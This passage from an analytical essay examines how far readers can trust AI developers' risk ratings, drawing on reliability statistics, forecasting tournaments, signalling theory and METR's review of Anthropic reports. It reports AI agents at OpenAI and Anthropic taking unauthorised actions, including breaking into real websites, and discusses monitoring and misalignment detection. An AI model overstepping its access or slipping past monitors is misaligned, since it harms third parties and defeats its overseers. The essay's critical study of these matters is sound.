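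Each year without the event multiplies the odds favouring an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 10% by 0.999 / 0.9. The evidence favours the lower risk by 20 to 1 after about 29 such years, the solution to (0.999 / 0.9)ⁿ = 20. Smaller risks take far longer to tell apart.

| Yearly risks compared | Evidence from one quiet year | Quiet years needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% against 10% | 1.11 to 1 | 29 |
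| 0.1% against 1% | 1.009 to 1 | 331 |
| 0.01% against 0.1% | 1.0009 to 1 | about 3,300 |

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than its absence. If one happened in the first year, it would favour the 10% risk over the 0.1% risk by 100 to 1.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, but the risk from AI changes over time. Anthropic's main model changed several times between October 2025 and August 2026, so a 29-year record would cover dozens of different systems. Even if the model had not changed, the six months between the company's two risk reports would have provided evidence of only about 1.05 to 1.

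The evidence may be even weaker for extinction. Some philosophers argue that people can learn nothing about extinction risk from having survived, because they could not have observed anything else. Others think survival is ordinary evidence of a low risk, because it is more likely if the risk is low. On either view, a few years of survival cannot show that an AI developer was right to call the risk "very low".

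### Clean tests and very reliable software

Developers can collect many more test results than yearly outcomes. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

That many trials may take only an afternoon, but a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not low for a widely used model. At that rate, the 133 million exchanges that Anthropic's contractors produced would include about 133,000 failures. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures in those exchanges was below one, the company would need about 400 million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use.

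Engineers had the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software that should fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule, testing this would require one copy to run without a failure for about 342,000 years, or ten thousand copies to do so for about 34 years.

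Multiplying the failure rates of redundant systems gives a sound estimate only if the systems fail independently. If three teams write the program separately, and each version fails once in 1,000 cases, independence would mean that all three fail together only once in a billion. But experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish independence by experiment at such low failure rates. Developers who rely on several layers of safeguards have the same problem. According to The Next Web, the internal setting that mistakenly disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors also disabled the logging of suspicious exchanges.

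Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor starts with no real idea of a system's failure rate and sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is about t / (t + s). After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of a thousand more is only 50%, and the chance of a million more is about 0.1%. To be confident in a million hours after a thousand-hour test, an assessor must have been nearly that confident before the test. Most of that confidence has to come from something other than the test, such as an understanding of the system's design, which is poor for AI models.

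### Precursors

A precursor is a less severe event that would be more frequent if the feared outcome were more probable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission records such events at nuclear power plants, for example the failure of a backup pump, and estimates the probability that each would have led to reactor core damage. If ten events in a year each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, together they represent a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The method works because engineers know which further failures would have to happen before the core was damaged. Nobody has a comparable model of the steps from a minor AI incident to a catastrophe.

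Possible precursors have been reported. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that in 30 days the company found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity. Some users had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic could not tell whether they intended harm, and the people in its detailed case studies were working scientists.

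A reader would need to know how often harmless research produces the same traces. If scientists who only want access to a blocked service behave much like people developing weapons, 35 cases are almost as probable when the risk is low as when it is high, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The count also depends on how hard Anthropic looks. If the count rose to 70 the next month, misuse might have doubled, or Anthropic might have improved its detection. Counts are more useful when a developer keeps its detection method fixed and publishes how many conversations it searched.

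People can also mistake precursors of an accident for signs of safety. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had damaged the seals on the Shuttle's boosters on several flights without destroying the vehicle. Feynman criticised NASA for treating these flights as evidence of safety, even though the damage showed that the seals were not working as designed.

### Forecasts of nearer events

Forecasters who predict the next three years well might also deserve more trust about the year 2100. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, made it possible to test that idea. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together superforecasters and specialists in fields relevant to human extinction. The two groups disagreed about AI in particular. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would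 cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, compared with about 3% for the median AI specialist.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The table shows the probabilities the groups had given to what AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The figures come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*.

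| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on every line. All four results depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which favours the specialists' view of AI progress by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, they would favour it by about 65 to 1. They also concern the speed of progress, and someone who is right about that can still be wrong about the danger.

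Superforecasters did better on the climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected more change on both subjects, so they were more accurate than the superforecasters only where change was fast. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute then compared each participant's short-run forecasting accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

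Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-term risks despite this result, which rests on only 38 questions, many about slow trends or improbable events that did not occur. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, and questions on which that rule does well are of little use for identifying people who would foresee an unprecedented event. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer group estimates to any single person's p(doom).

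The results of shorter-term forecasts can still show that a long-term estimate rests on a mistaken belief. A superforecaster who gave a low risk of extinction because they expected AI to progress slowly no longer has that reason and should revise the estimate, but one who expected even very capable AI to be easy to control has no such need to revise. The next large set of questions will close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

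### Checking the premises

Every risk rating depends on factual claims that people can check without waiting for a catastrophe. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters undermined one of the claims supporting its February rating for non-novel weapons. The company admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as The Next Web reports, and revised the rating. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the new rating in French, which translates as "low but not negligible".

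Anthropic also looked for signs of harm by having Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent through the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

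The search supports that conclusion, but staff read only a random sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Even if about 35 of the 378 had been concerning, a sample that size would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. A malicious person would have been hardest to notice in this category, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors. No search of transcripts can show whether anyone went on to build a weapon, so Anthropic could check only a premise and a possible precursor.

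Other premises have also needed correction. Three days after publishing its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that red-teamers had tested only one key component of its monitoring system. In the same month, an outside tip revealed that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to the company's models. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview without its biological filters.

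The February rating for automated research had a different weakness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of Anthropic's tests could no longer measure improvement, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if those 16 had been a random sample and had all agreed, up to 17% of a large staff could have disagreed. The survey also measured opinions about the model's abilities, which could be mistaken even if all the staff shared them.

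These discoveries give a rough idea of how often safety arguments are flawed, which is an input to the model-uncertainty formula. Within six months, Anthropic had found a false premise behind one of its four main February ratings. If each rating had only a 1% chance of such a flaw, the chance of finding at least one among four would be about 4%. Four ratings are a small sample, but the result suggests that readers should assume a chance well above 1%. Anthropic likewise said that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely.

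Checking a rating's premises can weaken the rating more easily than confirm it. If the filters had worked everywhere, readers would have known that one safeguard was in place, but not how many people wanted to build a weapon or how much a model would have helped them.

### Whether related estimates agree

Readers can also check numerical estimates against each other. A catastrophe that kills at least a million people cannot be more probable than one that kills at least a hundred thousand, and a risk of 1% a year cannot amount to 2% over a decade. Verbal ratings allow only crude versions of this test, such as noticing that a total risk is rated lower than one of its parts.

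Some numbers in Anthropic's August report permit a finer check. According to thezvi, the company estimated a 1–10% chance that each well-resourced group would try to develop a novel biological weapon far worse than COVID-19, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a successful weapon would be used or released. Multiplying the lowest values gives 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. The overall estimates he mentions are exactly ten times higher, at 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Thezvi asked how many groups Anthropic had in mind, and the tenfold difference would be consistent with about ten.

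Anthropic's high estimate, 1 in 50 per decade, is about 0.2% a year. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk survey put the risk of any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. If both figures were right, two thirds of such epidemics would involve novel weapons far worse than COVID-19, which is hard to believe. The experts' estimate for a world in which AI matches top virologists was 1.5% a year, which would reduce the share to a more plausible 13%.

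Agreement proves much less than disagreement. If every estimate in a set were ten times too low, they could still fit together perfectly.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Some methods compare people's answers with other people's answers instead of with outcomes. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), forecasters earn a reward for predicting the median forecast of a separate, skilled group. If they expect that group to try hard to find the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a version of this method for questions that would take too long to resolve.

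The economist Drazen Prelec suggested another method in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Respondents give their own answer and also predict how common each answer will be. Suppose 30% of specialists say that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is above 1%, but the group's average prediction was 20%. Everyone who gave that answer receives ln(30/20), or about +0.41 points. The other 70% put the risk at 1% or lower. The group had predicted 80% for that answer, so they each receive ln(70/80), or about −0.13 points. Respondents also earn points for predicting the group's answers accurately.

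The method rewards answers that are more common than people expected. Prelec reasoned that people treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so those who hold a view expect it to be more common than those who don't hold it expect. Under his assumptions, if everyone else answers honestly, an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than expected.

Both methods can encourage people to think carefully and report what they believe, but neither can correct an error that everyone shares. Shared errors are a considerable danger in AI because specialists' estimates are far from independent. A forecaster who wants to match the median may do best to repeat a famous figure such as 10%. Similarly, developers scored by comparing their answers with each other's could all get perfect marks by writing "very low".

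### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic took harmful, unauthorised actions. The events at OpenAI ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In one set of Anthropic's tests, thezvi reports, models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

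Three incidents in 141,006 is a rate of about 1 in 47,000. A developer who had run 3,000 similar trials beforehand would have had a 94% chance of seeing no incidents, so a serious incident in wider use can follow a clean set of tests.

The earlier ratings included no prediction of such events. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 relied on claims about Claude Opus 4.6's goals and its ability to deceive testers, and neither claim implies how many break-ins to expect. A model that pursued its assigned task too far, or mistook a real website for part of an exercise, might not have contradicted either claim. The threat model also excludes honest mistakes. Thezvi objects that most of the harm at OpenAI was incidental to the agents' goals, so a definition limited to intentional harm could exclude the kind of event that had just occurred.

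Some of the reasoning behind the August rating is easier to test. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, sets out one of Anthropic's arguments in four steps. A misaligned model would probably have to try a harmful action many times, many of these attempts would take place where monitors could see them, the company would probably detect at least one, and it could then limit the damage. If monitors had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, they would have an 88% chance of catching at least one in 20 attempts.

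The missed break-ins show a weakness in that calculation. A large number of opportunities doesn't guarantee detection, because attempts can go unnoticed however many there are if nobody is monitoring the environment. However, these break-ins occurred in tests, and Anthropic's argument mainly concerns its internal use of models, where it has more monitoring.

Much of the company's argument depends on how well it can detect misalignment, because several claims rest on its not having seen signs of severe problems. Suppose a reader initially gives a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned. If the company would have noticed in 90% of such cases, seeing no signs reduces that chance to 1.1%. If it would have noticed in only half, the chance falls to 5.3%. The break-ins should therefore make the absence of other bad news less reassuring, even to readers who think the break-ins showed no dangerous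 aims.

It is much harder to say how far the incidents should have moved the rating. A reader who thinks they were three times as likely if the risk was high as if it was not would raise a 10% chance of high risk to 25%. Another might think any capable agent would do the same in a badly configured test, and leave the estimate at 10%. Anthropic's staff had a similar disagreement. The company published a review of the draft, generated with Mythos 5, that describes the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If Anthropic had written down in February how many such incidents it expected by August, staff could at least have started from that prediction when they debated the rating.

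### When a number is easier to check than a word

A numerical estimate can be proved wrong only if it leads to a prediction about something people can observe. Without such a prediction, it lacks the advantage over words that people who favour numerical estimates often claim.

| Statement | Contains a number | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Yes | Almost nothing. Survival would favour a 0.1% chance by only 1.11 to 1 |
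| The risk from misalignment is "low" | No | Nothing specific |
| The biological-weapons filters cover all of our contractors' traffic | No | One platform without filters |
| A model that scores 85% on CoBench could replace our research staff | Yes | A model that scores 85% and cannot do their work |

Anthropic's CoBench tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. According to thezvi, Anthropic regards 85% as the level at which a model could fully replace research staff, and Model 2 scored 62.8%. This claim is easy to check because it connects a score to work that people can watch a model do. The statement about filters is the easiest of the four to refute, even though it contains no number.

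Numbers have an advantage when the prediction is uncertain. "We do not expect a serious incident" leaves room for argument after an incident, whereas "10%" can be scored with a scoring rule. A developer could include ten such forecasts in every risk report, covering events like a model reaching a system it was not supposed to reach or an outside tester finding a way around a filter. Two reports a year would produce 20 outcomes a year. If the developer had given each event a 10% chance and six of the 20 happened, it would be hard to call the developer well calibrated. If the events are independent, the probability of six or more happening is about 1%.

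One year of these forecasts could reveal overconfidence that decades without a catastrophe would not. A good score would be less conclusive, because people's accuracy on near-term questions in the tournament was not clearly related to their beliefs about extinction.

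## When a developer's statement deserves belief

A record of near-term forecasts would take a year or more to build up, but readers have to judge a new risk report on the day it appears. Until they can score the developer's forecasts, they can only weigh its evidence, its motives and what it would lose by being wrong.

A statement has warranted credibility if there are good reasons to believe it. For a rating of "very low", the developer would rarely have written those words if the risk had been high, so the likelihood ratio is well below 1. Perceived credibility is how much people believe the statement. A charming spokesperson can raise it without any change in the evidence, and the public may no longer believe a company even when its evidence is excellent.

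### How the format affects trust in a forecaster

Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told 291 people about a volcanic eruption near a capital city. A volcanologist gave the chance that lava would travel 3.5 kilometres, far enough to reach the city. Some participants read that this was "unlikely", some read that it had a "20% likelihood", and others read both, in either order. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had gone beyond 3.5 kilometres, and then rated the volcanologist again.

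Every version of the expert lost credibility, even though events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The expert who had said "unlikely" lost the most, and the one who had said "20%" lost the least. Adding the number in brackets after the word protected credibility much less than giving the number alone. In two further experiments, about floods and forest fires, a range of 10–30% preserved credibility as well as a single figure did, and narrowing it to 15–25% made no significant difference. A forecaster who is too unsure to give one number therefore seems to lose no credibility by giving a range.

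The format had no robust effect on credibility before the outcome was known. It also had little effect on what people said they would do, such as evacuating the city or buying insurance. These decisions were hypothetical, so participants who ordered an evacuation "just in case" faced no real consequences.

The word "unlikely" probably draws attention to the event not happening, so people feel contradicted when it does. *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2018) found that people judged a forecast less correct if its wording drew attention to the opposite outcome from the one that occurred, for both low and high probabilities.

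If this explanation is right, a forecaster who says "unlikely" should gain more credibility than one who gives a number when the event does not happen. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* reports a test in which 258 people read about a financial adviser's forecast that a share price was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. People gave more credibility to the adviser who had used the number when the price rose (by 0.96 standard deviations), and to the one who had used the word when it fell (by 0.80).

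An event with a 20% chance does not happen 80% of the time. A forecaster who cared only about reputation would therefore gain about 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.96, or 0.45 standard deviations, by using the word instead of the number. This is a rough figure from one imaginary investment, but the incentive should be even stronger for rarer events. An AI developer that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" will almost always look right, and will get more credit for it than one that wrote "1%". Yet the advisers in the experiment had given equivalent forecasts, so neither deserved more trust than the other.

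A second experiment in the same paper found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation. Some readers may therefore take "very low" as advice that nobody needs to act. The paper recommends giving forecasts in numbers and supporting any advice with explicit arguments.

### Cheap talk

To judge whether a statement deserves belief, a reader has to consider why the developer would make it. The standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, and economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. Its premises are:

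1. A sender knows the size of something, here a risk. A receiver knows only how probable each possible size is.
2. The sender chooses a message. Every message is free, and the receiver cannot check it.
3. The receiver then takes an action that affects both of them, such as deciding how strictly to regulate.
4. For any given risk, the sender and receiver would prefer somewhat different actions, and both know how different.
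5. Both reason correctly. The sender picks the message with the best effect, and the receiver knows when the sender would use each message.
6. They do all this once.

Sobel and Crawford proved that the sender will never reveal the exact risk under these conditions. At best the sender divides the scale into intervals and reveals which one contains the risk. (Their published proof had errors, but the theorem is correct, as Kono and Kandori (2021) showed when they repaired it.)

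Suppose the risk is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The receiver wants an action that matches the risk, and the sender wants one that is 0.05 lower. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they wanted.

If the receiver believed exact numbers, a sender who knew that the risk was 0.60 would write "0.55". A receiver who understood this would add 0.05 to every number, so the sender would write "0.50", and the receiver would have to add more. Exact numbers can never be stable, because the sender always benefits from a small lie.

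Intervals can be stable because they leave only large lies. A receiver who learns that the risk is between two values does best to act on the midpoint. At the cut-off t between two messages, the sender must be indifferent between them, so the action the sender wants, t − 0.05, must be equally far from both midpoints. If the lower interval starts at s and the upper one ends at u, this means

t − 0.05 = ½ × [(s + t)/2 + (t + u)/2]

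which simplifies to

u − t = (t − s) − 0.2

Each interval is therefore 0.2 narrower than the one below it. Three intervals that fill the scale have widths of 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. A fourth message would need an interval of width −0.05, so three messages is the maximum. Dean (2017) teaches this method for the general case in *Cheap Talk*.

| Message | Risks it covers | Receiver's estimate | Typical error |
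|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| "Medium" | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| "High" | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The sender who knows that the risk is 0.60 now tells the truth, because saying "low" would understate the risk by more than the sender wants. This sender wants an action of 0.55. Saying "medium" produces 0.70, which is 0.15 too high, but saying "low" would produce 0.27, which is 0.28 too low.

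A reassuring message is the least precise kind. "Low" covers more than half the scale, and the receiver's typical error after hearing it is four times as large as after "high". Allowing numbers does not help, because the sender would write the same number, such as "0.27", for every risk from 0 to 0.53. Dean remarks that the names of football teams would convey just as much information.

The scale can also be logarithmic, running from a risk of one in a million to certainty, with every tenfold step the same length. A shift of 0.05 then means the sender wants the receiver to act as if the risk were half its actual size. "Low" would cover everything from one in a million to 0.16%, "medium" would run from there to 16%, and "high" would cover the rest. Even this modest wish to reassure would leave "low" covering risks that differ by a factor of about 1,600.

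How much the sender can reveal depends on how far the two sides' preferences differ. If the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.05, seven messages would be credible. If it were 0.25, none would be, and the receiver should ignore the sender. Ignoring the sender is also a stable outcome when the gap is small, because a sender nobody believes has no reason to choose words carefully.

This distrust also hurts the sender, whose average loss with three messages is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if the sender could only tell the exact truth and the receiver knew it. A developer in this position would therefore want to commit to honesty before learning the risk, but once it knew the risk, it would want to adjust the figure in its favor. Its advance promise gives little assurance unless somebody else can enforce it.

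### How well the model fits AI developers

Developers know much more than outsiders about their unreleased models and internal monitoring, and nobody can check an overall rating of "very low" in time. Their interests only partly overlap with the public's. A catastrophe would ruin the company too, but a company that sells access to its models usually gains if customers and regulators worry slightly less than they should.

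Readers don't know how much a developer's preferences differ from their own, and they don't always know even the direction of the difference. A developer might want its models to seem more dangerous, because dangerous models seem powerful or because the apparent danger could lead to strict rules that would hurt smaller competitors. The receiver in the worked case can correct for a known bias of 0.05, but someone reading a risk report may correct by too much, too little or in the wrong direction.

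The model also leaves out reputation. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from its models about ten times in a year, so if readers caught it in a falsehood, they would probably doubt its next report. But a falsehood only damages a developer's reputation if people discover it. A developer has good reason to report accurately where its filters run, since a leak or an outside tip could expose a false claim. It has much less reason to be careful about whether it calls the total risk "low" or "medium", because a misleading rating is harder to expose.

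Customers, investors, legislators and the developer's own staff all read the same public report. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends the cheap-talk model to several receivers. Suppose a developer wants customers to act as if the risk were 0.05 lower than it is and legislators to act as if it were 0.05 higher. If it cares equally about both and has to tell them the same thing, it does best by stating the exact risk, because misstating it in either direction would lose more with one audience than it gained with the other. In private briefings, the same developer would have a motive to mislead each group. A public report loses this advantage if the developer wants to reassure everyone who reads it.

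Finally, many people find lying unpleasant even when they won't get caught, and a company needs several people to cooperate to publish a false report. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts older theories of cheap talk, in which senders can say anything, with older theories of verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Risk reports contain both kinds of statement, often on the same page.

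### What silence about checkable facts implies

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the theory of verifiable disclosure in separate papers in 1981, and were much more hopeful than Sobel and Crawford. They argued that companies will volunteer even unflattering facts, because readers treat silence as bad news.

Suppose four developers have each measured how often users get past a safety filter, and the results are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Each can publish its true figure or nothing. If nobody publishes, readers assume the average, 25%, for everyone. The developers with 10% and 20% look worse than they are, so they publish. Readers then know that the silent developers average 35%, which gives the one with 30% a reason to publish. Only the developer with 40% stays silent, and readers can infer its figure from that.

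This reasoning works only if readers know that the developer has the figure and assume the worst when it is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the reasoning in a laboratory game between senders with private information and receivers who acted on what they were told. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. The senders had accurate beliefs, on average, about how receivers would act, and withheld information accordingly.

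In the filter example, overly trusting readers might assume 28% for a silent developer. The developers with 30% and 40% would then both say nothing, and readers would underestimate their average by seven percentage points. A VoxEU article about the research concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Readers of AI risk reports are worse off than customers who can learn from bad purchases, because catastrophes don't give repeated feedback.

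Developers leave out a lot. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index on which developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency. Six large ones scored zero for basic information about their models, and none adequately reported how much of its test material had also appeared in its training data. If readers punished silence as the theory predicts, companies with good figures would have published them.

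Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave details out of a safety report. Publishing a full set of test questions about biological weapons, for example, could help someone build such a weapon, so a gap in a report may reflect either a poor result or proper caution. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors who cannot publish such material let qualified reviewers examine it in confidence. If even that is impossible, they would allow the claim as context, but not as proof that a model is below a danger threshold or safe enough to release.

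The proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so it would not bind a company that publishes a risk report on its own website. Readers can still apply its principle by giving a claim only as much weight as the independently checkable evidence supports. Overall ratings do badly by that standard. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential safety claims are the hardest to reproduce. Outsiders can rerun many standard capability tests, but they usually cannot trace how a developer reached a conclusion such as "low risk to critical infrastructure".

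### METR's review of a "very low" rating

Outside reviewers can partly solve this problem by examining evidence that the public cannot see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report. METR (2026) also had access to an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version.

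In its most revealing review, published on 8 May 2026, METR accepted the "very low" rating for automated research in Anthropic's February report but found the supporting evidence inadequate. METR relied on its own tests and on the fact that, months after Opus 4.6 came out, there were no credible public reports that the model had automated any important scientific field.

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
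|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| It would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

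The main evidence was the survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR, the most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 49% and someone who put it at one in a million would both have chosen it. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting staff write in any percentage. Anthropic could not convincingly conclude "very low" from answers that showed only whether staff put the chance above or below 50%.

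Five of the 16 participants initially chose a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic had counted this person as a "no".

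METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. If some of the other 11 had misread the question and given too reassuring an answer, this procedure would not have caught the mistake. Anthropic also told staff, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to decide whether to rule out a capability level, and it described the abilities in the table with the crucial question as ones "that we don't expect to see".

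METR's remaining objections were to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not *fully* automate AI research, but METR objected that AI might speed up progress dangerously while people still chose the research direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences because it assumed that AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

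Such a review should change a reader's mind more when the reviewer runs its own tests. In the earlier example, a developer's rating of "low" moved a reader from a 10% to a 7% chance of high risk. If a reviewer that runs its own tests would endorse this rating in 95% of low-risk cases and 30% of high-risk ones, its endorsement would lower the reader's figure to about 2.3%. A reviewer that could only read what the developer provided might endorse the rating in 80% of high-risk cases, and the figure would then fall only to 5.9%. METR's review of the February section is closer to the first case, because METR had evidence of its own.

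Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of its report. A veto can make favourable reviews nearly worthless as evidence, because the company may have blocked the unfavourable ones. However, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. Anthropic then allowed the review, which was critical, to be published unredacted. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a review.

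The review was also slow. METR received the supporting material on 6 March, more than two months before publication. In the meantime, Anthropic published its assessment of the more capable Mythos Preview, a model that METR's agreement with "very low" did not cover. When Anthropic's new risk report came out in August, thezvi noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, had the authority to request an outside review of the report but had not done so. METR reviewed parts of that report in the autumn.

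### Making false reassurance expensive

A developer can also make its statement more credible by making a commitment that would be expensive only if the statement were false. Suppose it promised to pay $10 billion if its models caused a certain kind of cyber incident within a year. The promise would cost $1 million on average if the probability of such an incident were 1 in 10,000, and $100 million if it were 1 in 100. A company that believed the probability was 1 in 100 would be much less willing to make the promise. Such promises have to concern smaller incidents, because no payment could work this way for human extinction or for damage that exceeded everything the company owned.

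Many safety commitments instead penalize developers for reporting bad news. If a rating of "high" forces a company to delay a product, the company has another reason to avoid that rating. In the cheap-talk example, suppose such a rule widened the gap between what the sender and receiver want from 0.05 to 0.10. Only two messages would remain credible, and "low" would cover everything from 0 to 0.70. The rule might still be worthwhile because a delay could prevent harm, but it makes the developer's own rating less trustworthy. That is a reason to have someone else decide whether the company has reached the level that triggers the delay.

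Anthropic's February report contains a mild example of an incentive to overstate confidence. The company said that if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive. The extra reporting is probably too small a burden to distort a rating much, but a commitment to stop training would create a stronger incentive.

Governments can penalize false statements by law. California's SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they are carrying out and complying with their own safety frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. As Vishwarupe and colleagues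 note, the law sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

An undefined "very low" would be hard to prove false in court. So would "0.1%", unless internal documents showed that the company believed something else. The prohibition has more force for factual claims that support a rating, such as that filters cover every user or that outside experts tested a safeguard. The good-faith exception also weakens one excuse for avoiding numbers, since a developer that publishes an honest and reasonable estimate does not break the law just because the estimate turns out to be wrong. Cautious lawyers may still prefer vague words, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments but not probabilities.

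The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring a numerical estimate. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm. But the estimate can be qualitative or quantitative, and can take the form of a score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, or a probability distribution. The Code also gives the example of a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. A developer can therefore meet this requirement with a verbal rating, which would leave readers with all the problems of interpreting probability words.

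### Risk reports or safety cases

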